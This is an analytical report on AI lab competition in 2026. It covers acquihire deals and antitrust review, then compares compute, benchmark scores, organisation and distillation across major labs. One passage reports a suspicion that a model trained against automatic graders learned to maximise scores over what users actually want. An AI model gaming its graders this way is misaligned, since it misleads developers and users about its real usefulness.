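Labs rarely publish anything that would separate a new team's contribution from everyone else's. When Anthropic announced the Vercept deal, it reported that its Sonnet models had improved from under 15% in late 2024 to 72.5% on OSWorld, a test of how well a model can operate a computer. Anthropic had made this gain with its own staff before the Vercept team arrived, so it can't be a result of the acquisition.

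Cursor's work with SpaceX is more promising evidence. The companies collaborated on Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, according to Channel Insider's *SpaceX Completes $60 Billion Acquisition of AI Coding Startup Cursor*. Cursor presented Grok 4.6 as an early example of what the two could build together. If Cursor's engineers improved these models, they did so before SpaceX owned the company, which suggests that a partnership was enough. Cursor also gained access to SpaceX's chips during this period, and the extra computing power may have helped as much as the combined staff.

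The best-known individual contribution is from Shazeer, who helped lead the development of Gemini after returning to Google. Google also put many other researchers and huge amounts of compute into the same models, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from the Character.AI deal. A lab could estimate this better by comparing the projects a new team joined with similar projects it did not join, but none has published such a comparison.

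### When hiring a team counts as a merger

American companies normally have to report a large purchase to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, then wait up to 30 days before completing it. Microsoft and Inflection did not file a report, and the companies in later deals also acted as if the requirement didn't apply. Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids purchases of shares or assets that may substantially lessen competition, including purchases that the companies did not have to report.

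The legal scholar David T. Wong argues that people can count as assets under section 7 of the Clayton Act. In his view, a large company that hires the leaders and core engineers who made a start-up valuable has acquired the start-up's most important asset, even if the start-up remains independent. National Law Review's *How AI talent deals are testing Clayton Act Section 7* describes his argument and applies it to Windsurf. Fridman makes a related argument about the reporting rules, treating the team's know-how and business information as the assets. She suggests that regulators consider the price, the number of people who move and whether the buyer continues the start-up's work.

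One objection is that a company doesn't own its employees the way it owns a patent. They may resign and join a competitor, and California strongly protects that freedom. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Acquihires and Antitrust* argues that the concern about these deals is misplaced. If officials could block a group from changing employers, they might also prevent its members from getting better pay. Fridman accepts that such deals can raise salaries and help good engineers reach more customers, but she wants regulators to examine the effects before a deal closes.

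Freedom to change jobs is a strong argument against treating ordinary recruitment as a merger, but a weaker one when the new employer also pays the old one hundreds of millions of dollars. Microsoft needed Inflection's shareholders to waive their claims, which would have been unnecessary if it had seen the 70 hires as unrelated job changes.

The CMA decided this question in 2024. Microsoft argued that people had resigned individually, that the deal did not depend on a minimum number accepting, and that Inflection still owned Pi and all its technology. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had nevertheless gained more than it could have by hiring people and buying assets separately, because the team brought established projects, shared knowledge and ways of working together. A team with relevant know-how could therefore fall under British merger law even without a licence.

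The CMA still cleared the deal in September 2024 because Pi had a very small share of chatbot use in Britain and had struggled to attract more users, and competitors didn't see it as an important threat. Microsoft kept the staff but lost its argument that the regulator couldn't review the deal. The CMA could therefore review a similar hire from a stronger competitor, and might not clear it.

American officials have talked a lot about these deals but done little in public. The FTC opened inquiries into Inflection and Adept in 2024. It had published no findings on Inflection by May 2026, and Hutchinson thinks both inquiries have stalled. In February 2026 Senators Elizabeth Warren, Ron Wyden and Richard Blumenthal urged the agencies to investigate. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has said the agency would check that such deals were not a way around merger review, according to the International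 Center for Law & Economics' *Acquihires and Other Antitrust Ghost Stories*.

The warnings became more specific in March, when a senior FTC official said that the deals clearly involved assets covered by antitrust law (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Official Says 'Reverse Acquihires' Come With 'Risk'*). A week later, the agency's top antitrust official said that they appeared to be designed solely to avoid reporting (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*). The FTC already has a rule against structuring a deal to avoid a filing. In 2019, Canon and Toshiba paid $5 million to settle accusations that they had done so in a $6 billion sale.

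In Europe, Hutchinson cites a Reuters report from August 2025 in which a departing EU antitrust official said that such deals faced scrutiny.

To block or undo a deal under section 7, American officials would also have to persuade a court that it threatened competition. That is difficult when the start-up is small and might have failed anyway. In September 2026 NAAG, the national association of state attorneys general, published an article suggesting that a start-up's funding, product plans and reputation among competitors could help show what it might have become. In a 2023 case about cancer tests, a federal appeals court accepted that companies could compete through research before most of them had anything to sell. That reasoning might help in a case about an AI start-up, but no court has settled whether hiring a start-up's team counts as an acquisition.

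If regulators required companies to report licence-and-hire deals, the deals would lose much of the speed that makes them attractive to labs. Some labs would probably buy the whole start-up instead, which would usually be better for its investors and remaining staff. Others might make individual job offers and pay the start-up nothing, which would leave its investors and remaining staff worse off than under a licence-and-hire deal.

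## Why labs with similar resources get different results

How a lab is organised probably affects how good its models are, but no single feature of organisation explains the results of all five of the large American labs. Their ranking also changed several times in 2026, sometimes within weeks, which is faster than a company can change how it works.

### Compute and model rank in late 2026

The table shows Epoch AI's compute estimates alongside scores on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently. The index combines nine tests of office work, programming, science and general knowledge. The scores for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are from November 2026, and the others are from late October.

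| Lab | Compute in December 2025, millions of H100-equivalents (90% interval) | Best model on the index | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Gemini 4 Neon | 61 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Muse Wonder Full | 50 |
| SpaceX's AI division | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | Grok 4.7 | 50 at most |
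| Moonshot | – | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 |
| DeepSeek | – | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32 |

Anthropic's score comes from PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, and Google's from Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Meta's follows from Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), which put Muse Wonder Full nine points behind a Google model that scored 59. Grok 4.7 can't have scored more than 50, because on 27 October only Anthropic and OpenAI had models above that level.

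Epoch AI has not yet estimated the compute of Chinese labs. It also has no figure for the part of Amazon that develops models, which it thinks could be quite large. No lab publishes its research headcount, and even for Anthropic, estimates of technical staff range from about 1,400 to 2,700.

Four of the five American labs rank in much the same order by compute and by model performance. Anthropic, the only clear exception, was third in compute but had the best model. With only five labs, a random order would match the compute order at least this well about 12% of the time, so the match is weak evidence that compute decides the ranking.

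Errors in the compute estimates could explain some of Anthropic's position. If the errors are independent, the uncertainty intervals imply about an 8% chance that Anthropic had more compute than OpenAI in December 2025, and about a 20% chance that it had more than DeepMind. Anthropic also used a larger share of its compute for research. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers, while research and training took at least half of Anthropic's compute spending in early 2025 and two thirds a year later. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is 46% in total compute, but between 11% and 42% in research compute.

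The estimates are also nearly a year older than the scores. Epoch AI cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5–6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. If those forecasts were right, the two labs now have about the same amount of compute.

The gap in model quality is just as uncertain. Fable 5.2 leads only at its highest effort setting, where it works longest on each task. One setting lower, the top models tie at 62, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) instead ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, although it did badly at software engineering.

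The choice of tests matters even more. According to Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 53 in September on the version of the index then in use. On the version introduced in late October, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49 and GPT-6 Astra scored 57.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are therefore too close to rank reliably by compute or model performance. Meta's result is harder to explain, because its best model scored 15 points lower than Anthropic's even though its lab had only about a sixth less compute at the end of 2025.

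### Concentration on a few products

A lab with few products can give each one more chips, data and people. Anthropic concentrated early on programming, which suits reinforcement learning because software can automatically check whether code works. Programmers also pay for good tools, and Anthropic's own researchers use them. The company's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, when demand was growing fastest for programming and AI agents.

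Anthropic's models are still strong at programming. On FrontierCode 2.0, a private test of whether the maintainer of a real software project would accept a model's changes, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46% in October and the closest models from other labs scored 42%, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Programming makes up a quarter of the index, so specialising in it directly helps a lab's score.

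Google is the main exception. It develops models for robots and video as well as text, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 has sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines. Yet Gemini 4 Neon scored 59 as a programming agent, against 58 for both Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and cost about half as much per task. A company as large as Google may be able to pursue many products at once while giving each enough resources.

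Closing products has not reliably moved a lab up the ranking. OpenAI led the index in January 2026, announced in March that it would close Sora, its video generator, and trailed Anthropic by nearly five points in June. SpaceX also cut side projects in the autumn, but on 10 November Musk wrote that the coming Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Opus 5.5, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). It may be too early to see the benefit. But labs often cut side projects because they are already behind, so a narrow range of products can be a result of poor performance even if focus helps a lab improve.

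### Stable leadership and DeepMind's summer

Stable leadership is one possible explanation, because leaders who stay can keep to a research plan for years and their staff have less reason to wonder whether their project will survive. Anthropic fits this explanation best, since its seven founders still control the company together. SpaceX's AI division doesn't fit, because it has rarely been near the top even though Musk has run it since he founded xAI.

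DeepMind's change of leadership in August 2026 is a better test because it has a clear date. The lab was already struggling. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said that its flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, would arrive in June, but it still had not been released in early September. By then Google's best model ranked only tenth on the index, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, posted a mocking "gemini who?" on X after a new Meta model passed all of Google's.

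During this period, Jeff Dean left and Demis Hassabis gave up daily control. Staff told Nolan that morale was low, and DeepMind did not respond to her questions about its hiring figures.

Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on 28 October, about eight weeks after Google had ranked tenth, even though Google's leadership had been unstable. Google released four models in seven weeks that autumn.

The new leadership can't take most of the credit either. Google was already promoting Gemini 4 in July, according to Aragon Research's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2*, so much of the work must have begun under Hassabis and Dean. If losing senior researchers hurts DeepMind, the effect is more likely to appear in its 2027 models.

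### Who decides on compute

A lab inside a larger company has to compete for chips with the rest of the business, which could explain some of the differences in results. Google's situation supports this explanation, because DeepMind probably gets less than half of the company's chips. In the summer of 2026, Google was supplying chips to Anthropic while its own flagship model was late. However, more chips might not have fixed the cause of that delay.

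Meta's experience shows that a chief executive's promise of chips is not enough to produce a leading model. In 2025, Mark Zuckerberg told recruits that the company's new superintelligence division would have "industry-leading levels of compute", and Epoch AI thinks Meta may since have shifted more of its chips to frontier AI. In October 2026, the division still had the fourth-best model among the American labs, or possibly the fifth.

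SpaceX is a stronger counterexample. Musk could give Grok any chip he wanted, yet in 2025 the company used less than half of Colossus. A lab benefits from controlling its compute only if its engineers and software can use the chips.

### Deadlines and reorganisation

A lab loses time when it reorganises, because people change managers, learn new code and abandon half-finished experiments. Tight deadlines can add to the delay if engineers put off repairs that would save time later.

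In 2026, SpaceX's AI division went through a merger in February, a wave of departures in the spring and project closures in the autumn. It also replaced JAX and SGLang, two widely used software packages, with its own C and C++ code for reinforcement learning and inference. Starlink engineers helped because, according to Musk, their software for moving data between satellites and the ground turned out to suit AI training.

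SpaceX's larger goal kept getting delayed. The company was training Grok 5 in the spring, but in November Musk was still predicting that the model would beat Opus 5.5 in "2 or 3 months". That month Mike Nicolls, the head of the division, told employees that they were falling behind Anthropic, according to a New York Times report summarised by IBTimes UK.

But SpaceX got its best result when reorganisation should have hurt it most. On 12 August, six months after the merger, Grok 4.6 scored 61 on the index, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and two points behind Anthropic's best model, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026). Grok had gained 23 points in three versions. Musk told his engineers that month that they couldn't compete, but he was probably considering more than test scores, since few businesses were using Grok. The division's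 work with Cursor may also have helped Grok more than the reorganisation hurt it.

Meta doesn't fit the explanation. It set up its superintelligence division in the summer of 2025, split it into four groups within two months, and cut about 600 jobs that October. A year later its Muse Spark 1.3 scored 48, below the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI but above those from every other lab, including Google. The reorganisation may have been what Meta needed after the weak reception of its Llama 4 models.

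Comparing labs before and after they reorganise would be misleading. Companies tend to reorganise after an unusually bad result, and the next result would often be better even without the reorganisation.

### Links between research and products

A lab that works closely with its product teams learns what customers need and can release improvements sooner. DeepMind's run of releases in the autumn of 2026 suggests that its shift from open research to products helped somewhat, but the lab was organised in much the same way when Gemini 3.5 Pro was late.

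OpenAI is the exception. According to thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra solves very hard problems but often misunderstands what the user wanted, and most of the feedback on it was negative. Yet OpenAI should know better than anyone what people want from a model, because its products have more than a billion weekly users. Sam Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had "more work ahead" to make its models nice to work with, and said it would prioritize this in coming releases.

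Having many users may even lead a lab to train its models for the wrong things. A model trained against automatic graders can learn to get high scores instead of doing what customers want, and thezvi suspects this happened with Astra. More user data would help only if OpenAI used it to improve its grading.

### Release dates, data and luck

Some changes in the ranking depend only on who released a model last. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released flagship models within ten days in November. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November and Google put Gemini 4 Carbon on general sale the next day. Google's model had led the index for 12 days while only selected security specialists could use it, but it had lost first place by the time ordinary customers could buy it.

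SpaceX had similar bad luck in September. It released Grok 4.7 on the 21st, with a table comparing it mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5.1. But OpenAI already had a better model than Sol, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5 the next day.

OpenAI's progress gives a rough idea of how much release timing can explain. Its best score rose from 57 in early September to 62 in mid-November, or about half a point a week, based on Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). At that pace, Anthropic's lead over Google equals about eight weeks of progress, so the next release could easily reverse it. Meta's 15-point gap equals about seven months, which is too long for release timing to explain.

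Better training data could also put a lab ahead without better management or more chips. In Patel's experiment with small models, newer public data improved efficiency three times as much as newer training recipes did. Outsiders can rarely isolate this effect at the frontier, because labs change several things at once. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) reports that the model scored 38.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long command-line tasks, compared with 20.3% for Grok 4.6. The new model had harder training tasks, but it also had a larger base model and longer reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't tell which change mattered most.

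Luck affects results because a lab makes only a few very large training runs a year, too few for good and bad luck to cancel out. A hidden fault or a poor choice of data can spoil a run. Mertens and colleagues found large differences in efficiency between individual models even after accounting for their developer and compute. Some of that variation must be chance, though nobody knows how much.

### Copying a rival's outputs

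Distillation lets a lab replace some of its compute with a competitor's. The lab sends a stronger model many tasks, records the answers and any visible intermediate steps, and trains its own model to reproduce them.

The saving is largest for tasks the lab's own model rarely solves. If the model succeeds once in 100 attempts, reinforcement learning needs about 100 attempts to find one good solution to learn from. A stronger model may provide that solution on the first try. The lab also avoids paying experts to write solutions.

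In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If the answers averaged 2,000 tokens, they would total about 32 billion tokens. At Claude Opus 5's output price of $25 per million tokens, that would cost about $800,000, which even a poor lab could afford.

Distillation can't replace the rest of training, though. Those 32 billion tokens would be only about 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. The lab still needs chips to pretrain a base model good enough to learn from the answers.

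A copied model may also do well on familiar tasks and worse on new ones. When Artificial Analysis moved most of its index to private tests in October, the best open-weight model fell from three points behind the leader to 12. The leading open-weight models are all Chinese, so heavy distillation by Chinese labs could explain the wider gap. Developers could also have tuned their models to the public tests, or the new tests could have been harder and spread the scores out more.

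Moonshot has done more than copy other labs' models. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in October, the highest of any model, and a model can't easily beat the models it learned from just by imitating them. On the full index, it was only four points behind Meta's best model.

Distillation can help explain how a lab with few chips stays fairly close to the frontier, but it explains little about which lab leads, because the leader has no better model to copy.

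### Five labs and too many explanations

With so few labs, at least one explanation is likely to seem to work by chance. Suppose each of the five organisational explanations pointed to one of the five American labs at random. Each would have a 20% chance of pointing to the leader, and there would be a 67% chance that at least one did.

People also describe the same habits differently depending on a lab's results. A demanding founder looks decisive when the lab is winning but erratic when it is losing, and a wide range of projects goes from looking ambitious to looking like a distraction. Interviews from a bad month therefore tend to produce a list of faults, as they did at DeepMind in August, but most of those faults probably still existed when Google took first place.

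The next table shows how often the leader on the index changed in 2026. The results for the first two months come from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* and *Gemini Takes the Lead*, and the June results come from Artificial Analysis (2026). Artificial Analysis revised the index several times during the year, so margins from different months are only roughly comparable.

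| Date in 2026 | First place | Lead over the next lab, points |
|---|---|---|
| January | OpenAI (GPT-5.2) | 2 |
| February | Google (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | – |
| June | Anthropic (Claude Fable 5) | Nearly 5 |
| Mid-August | Anthropic (Claude Opus 5) | 2 |
| Early September | Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.1) and OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra) | Tie |
| 27 October | Anthropic (Claude Opus 5.5) | 1 |
| 28 October | Google (Gemini 4 Carbon) | 1 |
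| 9 November | Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2) | 5 |

A feature of a lab that stays the same all year can't explain why its rank rises and falls. Anthropic had the same founders and focus on programming in January, when it ranked second, as in November. thezvi writes that Anthropic struggled in the third quarter, when many users disliked its Opus models and found OpenAI's Astra impressive. By late October he thought Anthropic clearly had the best model again.

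Fixed features of a lab could still explain a lasting advantage. Anthropic held or shared first place on five of the six dates from June onwards, which would be unusual if the labs were equally good and luck decided each release. But Anthropic differs from its rivals in its focus, founders, low staff turnover and the share of compute it uses for research, so its success alone can't show which of these made the difference.

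A fairer test would make predictions before the results are known. Someone could record each lab's compute, leadership changes, closed projects and reorganisations now, predict the labs' ranking a year ahead, and repeat this for several years. The predictions would have to be more accurate than simply assuming the current ranking will stay the same. Even that assumption would have failed in 2026, when Google went from first place in February to tenth in September and back to first in October.
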